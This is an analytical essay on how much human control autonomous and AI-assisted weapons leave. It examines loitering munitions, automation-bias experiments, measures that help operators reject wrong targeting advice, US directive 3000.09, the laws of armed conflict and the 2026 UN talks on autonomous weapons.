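A fire-control sight on a rifle uses software to time the shot at a target the soldier has chosen. In a typical design, the soldier marks the target in the sight, then presses and holds the trigger. The sight measures the distance and the target's movement, calculates where the bullet and the target would meet, and releases the shot when the barrel points there. Letting go of the trigger before then cancels the shot. A turret can work the same way, with motors to aim the gun and an operator at a screen.

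The soldier has specified one object, and the decision usually has to stay valid for only a few seconds. Suppose the barrel lines up with the target two seconds after the soldier presses the trigger. If the soldier needs half a second to react and the bullet takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the soldier cannot stop the shot in response to anything that happens in the last three quarters of a second before the bullet arrives. Someone could run in front of the target in that time.

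An ordinary rifle has the same delays, but its user fires when shooting seems right, whereas the sight fires when a hit seems likely, which can be a different moment. A man who stops running and raises his hands becomes easier to hit, so the sight could fire just as the reason for shooting him disappears, unless the soldier notices and lets go of the trigger in time.

The longer a weapon waits before striking, the more its timing matters. In early 2025, The Fourth Law was testing software that drops a bomb at the best moment and then returns control to the pilot. Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night and set the timing of their strike among themselves. If such a group waits for 20 minutes, medics could arrive at the position, and the best moment to drop the bombs could also be when they would do the most harm to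 the people there.

### Harpy and other loitering weapons

A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy searches for radars. The person who launches it specifies an area and a class of target (radars whose signals match its settings) but may not know where any of those radars are. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is to launch the weapon.

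Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon by e-mail that there is always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, and that no current system has the loitering mode. But the company's promotional material described a Harpy that loiters for many hours, "detecting and attacking emitting targets". The two descriptions may refer to different versions, or the company may count the person who launches the weapon as being in the loop.

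Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, reports in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019) that Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours outside anyone's control. In that time, a radar that was off at launch may start transmitting, friendly troops may capture a radar, or a ceasefire may begin. A radar signal is fairly good evidence of what the object is, since little else transmits in quite that way, but it does not show who is standing next to the radar or whether it is on a hospital roof.

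The US military built a similar weapon to attack missile launchers but decided not to use it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes this weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Its tests were successful, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and added a signal that an enemy could attack.

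A rough calculation supports their worry about area. Suppose the 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) contain 16 lorries that resemble launchers, and the software mistakes 1% of such lorries for the real thing. If it inspects them all, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%

Doubling the area doubles the number of lorries and raises the chance to about 28%. A longer flight has a similar effect, because more lorries drive into the area.

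### Rules set in advance

A person can also authorise attacks without a particular target in mind, by setting a rule that applies whenever its conditions are met. The automatic modes of air defence systems apply such rules for a few minutes or hours at a time, but other rules last much longer.

The US Navy introduced the CAPTOR mine in 1979. It sat on the deep seabed and released a homing torpedo if it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. That rule had to stay valid for as long as the mine was active, but Work thinks the risk of a mistake was extremely low. The mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid.

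A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 used a much cruder rule. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), drawing on a report in New Scientist, describes ten small drones instructed to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it, according to a later Small Wars Journal article (2026).

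Under such a rule, safety depends almost entirely on the boundary of the area. Whoever drew it had to be sure that no civilian, Ukrainian scout or soldier trying to surrender would be inside when the drones arrived. The drones had cut their own communications link, so nobody could correct the boundary after that.

Ukraine's official position is that people must make any decision to strike, according to The Gaze. But the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently (Meduza, *NYT*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

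Defensive rules can go out of date too. The Fourth Law has proposed placing drones in front of a trench to watch the sky and launch themselves at approaching enemy drones. If a neighbouring unit starts flying a new model over the trench, the defensive drones may bring it down because their rule was written before the unit began using that model.

### How quickly a decision goes out of date

Suppose that changes important enough to call off an attack happen at random, once every τ hours on average. The chance that at least one has happened *t* hours after the decision is then

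1 − e^(−t/τ)

The table compares a busy place, where such a change happens every 10 hours on average, with a very quiet one, where it happens every 10 years. Both intervals are invented, as are the times for the sight, the drone and the standing rule.

| Arrangement | What the person specified | Time the decision must last | Chance of a change, busy place | Chance of a change, quiet place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
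| Rifle sight | An object | 2 seconds | 0.006% | Almost 0 |
| Locked drone | An object | 80 seconds | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| Harpy | A class in an area | 2.5 hours | 22% | 0.003% |
| Standing rule | A condition | 30 days | Almost 100% | 0.8% |

A rule that applies for a month in a quiet place is less likely to go out of date than one that applies for a single Harpy flight over a busy place. CAPTOR could therefore be fairly safe, and a time limit alone is a poor measure of control. The calculation covers only changes after the decision, so it leaves out errors in the decision itself, such as a pilot locking onto a school bus before the 80-second flight.

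### Does choosing a group count as choosing a target?

Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target or the "specific target group". Once a person approves an attack on a particular group, the weapon may choose among its members and remain semi-autonomous. Some readers object that a person who picks a group has not picked any target in it. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, answers that the directive explicitly allows groups.

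Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small warheads, called skeets, over a group of vehicles, and each can pick out an armoured vehicle by itself. The attack takes seconds and covers an area of a few hundred metres, so the vehicles below are almost certainly the ones the operator meant to hit.

Saxon regards the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons as increasingly "a distinction without a difference". That goes too far for the skeets, but the distinction is harder to draw when a group of targets spreads out or the weapon arrives late. Cook asks whether a person has still selected a target if the weapon reaches it days or weeks later.

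A more practical test, which the directive does not contain, would be whether the weapon could attack something that was not there when the person decided. The skeets could hardly do so in a few seconds, and a locked drone could only if its tracking failed. Harpy could, because a new radar may arrive after launch, and so could drones searching for the scattered remains of a tank formation. By this test, choosing a group counts as selection only while the group stays together and the weapon stays with it.

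On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, operators had sent the drone to that station, where its software was to choose the final target. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. Whether a person chose the target therefore depends on whether "target" means the station or the object the software was to select there. Meduza reports that the drones in these attacks had no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could have stopped them by radio after launch.

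News reports called the drone fully autonomous. That fits the American definition if each tank was a target, because the software selected the tanks. If the target was the station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, which would make the drone semi-autonomous but no less dangerous to the people there.

The drone also never reached a tank, because it failed to get round a nearby building. The immediate cause was that flying error, and the earlier cause was the decision to send explosives to a place where people buy fuel. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, and the published photographs show wreckage from other drones.

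### Is control beforehand still control?

Work argues that humans can control a weapon without being able to intervene after the attack starts, though that ability is useful in some cases. On this view, a person who knows how the weapon behaves, what the target is and who is nearby deliberately decides to attack, and the weapon then completes the sequence that person started. Supervising every skeet would take 40 people for an attack that lasts seconds. Work warns that requiring such supervision could push commanders back to unguided bombs, which also cannot be recalled and are much less accurate.

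This is convincing for the skeets but less so for Harpy, where the alternative could be a drone with a data link and an operator, at least if jamming does not block the link.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues more generally by analogy with a thermostat. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature even though it switches the heating on and off by itself. Limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates can give a soldier the same kind of control. Wood calls such weapons "will-extending", because they carry out what the user has decided, and contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems, which make the decision for the user.

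The main objection to deciding in advance is that nobody can judge circumstances that have not yet arisen. Whether an attack on a radar is justified may depend on who is beside it when the weapon dives, which the person who launched the weapon two hours earlier did not know. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control therefore proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes since the attack was planned.

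Cook repeats a reply by the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who point out that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult. This is a good reply to a demand for complete knowledge. However, although nobody can call back a thrown rock, it lands within seconds, roughly where someone aimed it, so its user can foresee nearly everything that matters. The user of a weapon that searches for hours has to foresee far more.

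Wood's thermostat example has the same difficulty. In one version, a colleague who falls ill in the cold comes to visit, and a smart thermostat lowers the temperature because its owner is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says the owner was in control and forgot about the colleague. That is fair if the owner knew about the visit. If the colleague arrived unannounced after the last chance to change the setting, the owner controlled the temperature but could not have taken the visit into account.

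Work argues that people must take responsibility for uncertainty. This settles who has to answer for a bad outcome, which matters, but it does not enable anyone to prevent one. Saxon fears that people will become mere "programmers of the law", who specify in advance how the law should apply and are absent when it is applied.

Cook proposes a middle way that judges weapons on three factors together: how long they act after people lose control, how large and how populated the area is, and how well they discriminate before attacking. A weapon that does poorly on one factor must do well on the others. An air-to-air missile does well because it flies for minutes and follows one aircraft, while an anti-personnel mine in a populated area fails.

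A weapon's strength in one respect may not make up for its weakness in another. A Harpy that recognised radars perfectly would still attack one after a ceasefire. Cook's idea of discernment is broad enough to include the circumstances of a strike, but a weapon can check only those that its sensors detect and its designers thought of.

Commanders can reduce what they have to foresee by shortening the weapon's search. In the busy place in the table, a limit of 20 minutes instead of two and a half hours would cut the chance of an important change from 22% to about 3%. The shorter limit would also make the weapon easier to defeat, because a radar crew that expects the limit could switch off for 20 minutes.

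## Displays, checks and training that help operators reject wrong advice

An officer approving targets at a headquarters or an operator watching a countdown can still reject a wrong recommendation, but nobody can correct a weapon once it is out of contact. Designers and commanders can make it more likely that people reject wrong recommendations. In the veto-window model, that means raising d, the chance that an operator with unlimited time would spot an error. A useful measure helps people tell wrong recommendations from right ones in the time they have. General suspicion is not enough, because an operator who refuses everything also refuses good advice.

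### Judging before seeing the advice

Suppose software has nominated a warehouse as a rocket store, and an analyst is checking it. Normally the analyst sees the nomination first. The analyst could instead study the pictures, enter "store", "not a store" or "unsure", and only then see the software's answer. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one hears and adjust it too little.

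Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with mock court cases. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. About half the participants made their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest saw the rating first.

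In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The people who judged first were then shown the rating and had to confirm or change their answer. Many gave up correct answers, and at that point only 43% of them were right, against 34% of the other group, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.256).

When they had to confirm or change the AI's wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 participants agreed with it, while 67 settled on "medium". Such doubt is enough to stop an attack that needs the operator's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it.

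People who judge before seeing the AI's advice also can't benefit from it at that stage when it is right. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who saw its rating first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the related point that deciding first can improve how people rely on an AI without helping them recognise when its judgement is better than theirs.

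The experiment closest to a military task had discouraging results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 558 participants recruited from a university and online. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

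When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Participants could not look at the symbol again, so an analyst who can reopen the picture is in a better position than they were.

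The order alone therefore seems to give weak protection. The software could also use the first answer, for example by holding the strike whenever the analyst's judgement contradicts the nomination, until someone records a reason for changing that judgement. Neither experiment tested this. Time pressure may also weaken the protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave slightly more weight to their own first estimate than to the AI's, but they appeared to give the AI's more weight when under time pressure.

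### Showing how the system's confidence changes

An operator can't tell from an overall reliability figure which recommendations to doubt. Suppose software makes 90 nominations and 80% are right, so 18 are wrong. Three of the errors are among the 60 nominations based on clear pictures, and the other 15 are among the 30 based on poor pictures. An operator who knows only the 80% figure has no reason to check one nomination more carefully than another. If the display shows low confidence for the 30 based on poor pictures, the operator can concentrate on those and encounter 15 of the 18 errors by checking a third of the nominations.

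McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. The aid, a neural network, helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

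Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This last result may not apply to weapons, because a pilot can feel whether the aircraft is recovering, but a missile crew gets no such feedback before it fires.

A similar display might still have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado shortly before the software would probably have reclassified it. A drop in the displayed confidence could have given the crew a reason to wait, if it had begun before they fired.

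The display can't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. A program may give a high score to the match between a building and its database entry even though the entry is ten years old. Something like this seems to have happened with the school in Minab. The score would have to reflect the age of the record as well as the quality of the match.

### Showing the evidence against a recommendation

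After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the US Navy developed a display that lists reasons to doubt a threat assessment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype. For each track, one panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, what is unknown, and what an officer has to assume to accept the assessment. For example, an officer who calls an aircraft a threat may have to assume that it carries a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check.

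Another part of the display shows the track's past altitude, with an arrow to show whether it is climbing or descending. In earlier tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced teams mixed up track numbers and remembered climbing aircraft as descending, much like the crew of the Vincennes.

Eight expert Navy teams tried an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each team handled two crowded peacekeeping scenarios with it and two without. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and took significantly more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats.

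These are good results from suitable participants, but they mainly concern noticing and responding to real threats. The researchers did not report whether the teams fired at fewer harmless aircraft, which was the evidence panel's intended purpose. They also could not test each panel separately. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding mistaken attacks, especially when the data conflicted and they had time to read the panel, but they spent more of their time on the panels they could take in quickly.

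A list of contrary evidence also depends on a person or program looking for that evidence. For Minab, the list would have needed to include the wall between the school and the base, or the school's website. Longer explanations are not necessarily better. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output themselves, and that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust.

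### A second reviewer with separate information

Adding a second reviewer does not always reduce errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs of students who shared the same aid and instruments made no fewer errors than people working alone. Two reviewers of a target are in a similar position if they both read the same file.

Suppose 100 nominations are wrong. Sixty rest on old records that nothing in the file contradicts, and the other 40 have some clue to the mistake in their files. The first reviewer catches half of those 40, leaving 80 errors. A second reviewer who reads the same files and catches half of the 20 remaining errors with clues finds only 10 more. If the second reviewer instead uses recent satellite pictures and public sources, and catches half of all 80 remaining errors, they find 40 more.

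Giving several people the same advice can also make their judgements more alike. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites experiments by Fügener and colleagues in which algorithmic advice reduced the benefit of combining several people's answers, because it displaced knowledge that only some of them had. A second reviewer should therefore judge the target before seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer.

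Two reports from different places may not be independent. For example, the same interference may have misled both Patriot batteries before the F/A-18 shootdown. A second opinion also helps only if it arrives in time and the person firing has to wait for it. The captain of the Sides judged the Iranian airliner correctly, but the Vincennes fired anyway.

There seems to be no published military trial of a second reviewer with separate information. The case for using one rests on the failure of pairs who shared information, and on the fact that two reviewers who err independently are less likely to both be wrong than either is alone.

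### Known false targets

Airports use software to test whether screeners are still paying attention. It occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. A headquarters could similarly test the people who review target nominations by slipping in files it knows to be wrong, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and recording how many they reject.

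Cases with a known right answer would show whether operators are checking a system's advice, which agreement rates can't show. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests automation bias, but officials may have good reasons to be cautious, and a prisoner can be more likely than most to reoffend and still probably not do so.

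The tests might also keep people alert when the software is very good. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. More accurate software is usually still worth having. If its errors fall from 100 to 20 per 1,000 nominations, and reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 20% of the errors instead of 50%, the number getting through still drops from 50 to 16. But it would have dropped to 10 if the reviewers had stayed as careful.

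Adding one false file for every 50 real ones would increase the workload by 2%, but it would take a while to learn how reliably any one reviewer rejects false files. A reviewer who rejects 12 of 20 has a success rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. After 100 false files, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but by then the reviewer would also have worked through 5,000 real files.

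Someone could bomb the school in the test file by mistake. To prevent this, the software would have to block false files from reaching a launcher and reveal each test as soon as the reviewer answers. This could work at a headquarters with hours to spare. It would be reckless in live air defence, because a crew might fire at a false track or dismiss a real missile as a test. Commanders there should keep such tests to simulators. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this method with military targeting staff.

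### Training on typical errors

General warnings that software can fail do little. Wrong advice still misled Skitka's students and Huegli's airport screeners after they had been warned. Operators would have to practise on wrong recommendations in training until they recognise them. For a Patriot crew, that means seeing friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, which crews before 2003 seldom did.

Operators need the most practice with unfamiliar situations. In Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful when pilots did not know the icing condition. The system's errors also change whenever developers update the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that drivers often receive new automated functions through a software update with written notes but no test, and it recommends qualification standards for users.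 An analyst trained on last year's version of Maven could likewise be watching for mistakes the current version no longer makes.

### The West Point experiment

The most direct military evidence comes from a survey experiment that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran at West Point. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course to take part, and 236 did. They compared these cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

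Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the picture obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

Participants answered, then usually received advice said to come from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer.

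The main comparison uses AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

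The adjusted rates are about twice as high as the 3.9% and 9.0% because they exclude trials in which the advice was right. If half the trials had wrong advice, the cadets followed it in 20 of 258 cases (7.8%) and the public in 143 of 796 (18.0%). These figures are close to the adjusted ones, so adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI changed little.

The 44.4% and 45.1% that Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion are probably weak evidence of distrust. Both figures count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, apparently including those who were already right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, which is too many if it included only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet. Many of the cadets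 counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the same answer.

More encouragingly, cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate either way (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets.

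The experiment can't establish that training made the cadets better at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers did not assign people to West Point at random, and cadets may differ from other students in motivation or ability. The surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

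All participants answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment also cannot show whether answering first helps. It did not test whether people miss targets that the software fails to flag, and nobody faced a countdown to automatic action. A stronger trial would randomly assign half the operators to error training, then test all of them on a system that acts if they do nothing.

### What the measures cost in time

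| Measure | Evidence from military tasks | Evidence from elsewhere | Extra time for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | No comparison with seeing the advice first | Mixed results in mock court cases | Enough for an unaided judgement |
| Confidence over time | Apparently none | Fewer stalls among instructor pilots | A glance |
| Evidence against | Navy teams did better with a display that included it | Research on explanations is mixed | Several seconds to minutes of reading |
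| Second reviewer with separate information | Apparently none | Pairs with the same information did no better | A second full review, partly in parallel |
| Known false targets | Apparently none | Airports use them routinely | Slightly more cases to review |
| Training on errors | Cadets did better, but their training was not randomised | Warnings alone did not prevent errors | None, but it takes time beforehand |

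A check that takes a few seconds can do more harm than good when a countdown is running. Suppose a list of contrary evidence raises the operator's chance of spotting an error from 80% to 95%, but reading it lengthens the median response time from 8 to 11 seconds. If the veto-window model's other inputs keep their original values, the chance of stopping a wrongful attack changes as follows.

| Window | Without the list | With the list |
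|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 47% | 33% |
| 15 seconds | 69% | 65% |
| 20 seconds | 77% | 82% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 93% |

The list helps only if the window is longer than about 17 seconds. A designer who adds it to a 10-second countdown must also lengthen the countdown, and the five-second minimum that campaigners have proposed would leave no time to read it. For very short windows, the realistic options are training and displays that an operator can read at a glance.

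A planned strike on a building leaves more time for checks. If the commander approves it on Monday for Thursday, a second reviewer could spend half an hour studying new satellite images without delaying the attack, though this would take extra staff time.

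## What law and policy require of the human decision

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule written for autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's operating environment. The phrase therefore sets no minimum for decision time or evidence.

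Some of the directive's other requirements are more definite, including that the controls make sense to a trained operator and show what the system is doing. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator for further input. This default applies only once the weapon reaches those limits, so within them it may still fire when nobody answers.

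### Review and exemptions

Senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces receive it. They check, among other things, that its design allows for human judgement and that tests have shown it works in realistic conditions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of this review, but not the legal part, if there is an urgent military need.

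Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Similar exemptions cover weapons that defend remotely operated vehicles, and some non-lethal weapons, such as jammers.

The exemption for defence makes sense for a close-in gun, since a missile the gun fails to stop could sink the ship. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to attack. A Patriot battery set to intercept missiles would probably qualify, yet in 2003 one shot down an F/A-18 after misidentifying it as a missile.

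The larger gap is at headquarters, where software that nominates buildings as targets is outside the directive and needs no such review, even if officers approve almost all of them.

### Pending changes in Washington

The White House ordered an update to the 2023 text in June 2026, due in early September. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. Just Security recommends that the update clarify what counts as a specific target group and cover software that plans attacks or proposes courses of action. The order's stated purpose was to "responsibly accelerate" military AI, so an update could also loosen the requirements.

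Congress may go further than the directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review into law and specify what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and return it to manual control. The system would have to provide them with adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

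These records would help the Pentagon determine whether anyone had used AI in a strike, which it could not do for strikes that killed civilians in Iraq. The draft deals with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so the duty might cover targeting software. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could begin to show how often crews correctly reject false alarms.

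The committee draft sets no minimum time for a decision and does not settle whether a system may fire if the operator does nothing. It would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The draft has no legal force until both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it.

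An AI company can also try to limit how the military uses its model. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had disputes that included the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. Excluding that use would keep a person in the decision to attack, but the model could still summarise the intelligence on a warehouse, rank it first among the day's targets and pass it to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve it.

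### The duty to verify

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states these duties most fully. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Protocol also requires them to treat a person, school or house as civilian in case of doubt.

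The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but the United States accepts that its commanders must take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A Patriot crew with one minute must make whatever checks fit into that minute, while a planner with three days must make far more. A planner who selects a building as a target from an old database and never looks at a recent picture has probably not done everything feasible. A program's recommendation adds little verification if the program relied on the same old entry.

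If its targets can wait, an army has a weak case for arguing that longer checks are not feasible, even when its reviewers have only a few minutes for each nomination. It could have postponed some of the strikes to give the reviewers more time.

The presumption of civilian status is the closest the law comes to a default. Sharkey argues that a veto window undermines this presumption, since the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects. The argument is persuasive when the software's label is the only evidence and the operator has had no time to check anything else. It is less persuasive for a ship's gun that the captain switches on only in an empty sea, because the captain has already resolved most of the doubt about civilian status.

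In practice, the duty to cancel an attack works only if somebody notices the mistake while they can still stop the attack. Nobody can call off an attack by a drone that has lost its link, so its user has to allow for that possibility when deciding whether to launch.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, including decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing governments agree that people who use or approve these systems should have enough training to understand the systems' limits, judge each situation and reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

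A government could probably meet the training commitment with a lecture, although warnings alone did little to help the airport screeners or the students in the flight simulator. A stricter commitment would require trainees to practice with wrong recommendations and someone to check their results.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in meetings to draft elements of a possible agreement.

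The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack alone, the area and duration of its operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out, and should ensure that somebody can deactivate it in time. These limits suit weapons like Harpy, whose user has to foresee what might change during the flight.

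The draft's only line on automation bias is that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It does not name a measure or a way to tell whether one has worked, although other clauses call for understandable displays and training. Automation bias matters most when a person has to approve what a machine proposes, but the draft's definition excludes systems that always wait for approval.

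This part of the draft was a recommendation in addition to states' legal duties. In its March statement to the experts, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked them to delete the words that separated this part from those duties and to negotiate the whole text into a binding treaty.

### What changed in September

The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, after rewriting parts of the text that week. The December wording therefore shows what states had provisionally accepted, which may differ from what they adopted.

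Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put two points of interpretation on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that a weapon's capabilities determine whether it counts as autonomous, not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, a drone that can run a whole mission alone would seem to count even if its users always keep an operator in charge of each attack. The second was that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of objects and the system chooses among them, the weapon counts as autonomous. Harpy is therefore autonomous under this interpretation, which does not settle what happens when the tanks in a formation scatter.

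IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. This may have been the most important change for the human decision. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, draws on the same report and adds that the two countries' diplomats removed a demand for "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours of the talks. The Post relied on unnamed sources, but Austria partly supports its report on the record. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The delegate did not name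 the delegations.

Governments also disagreed about what they had adopted. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control.

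Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report weaker than the discussions behind it but sufficient to start negotiating a treaty. The review conference in November did not start those negotiations. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russia.

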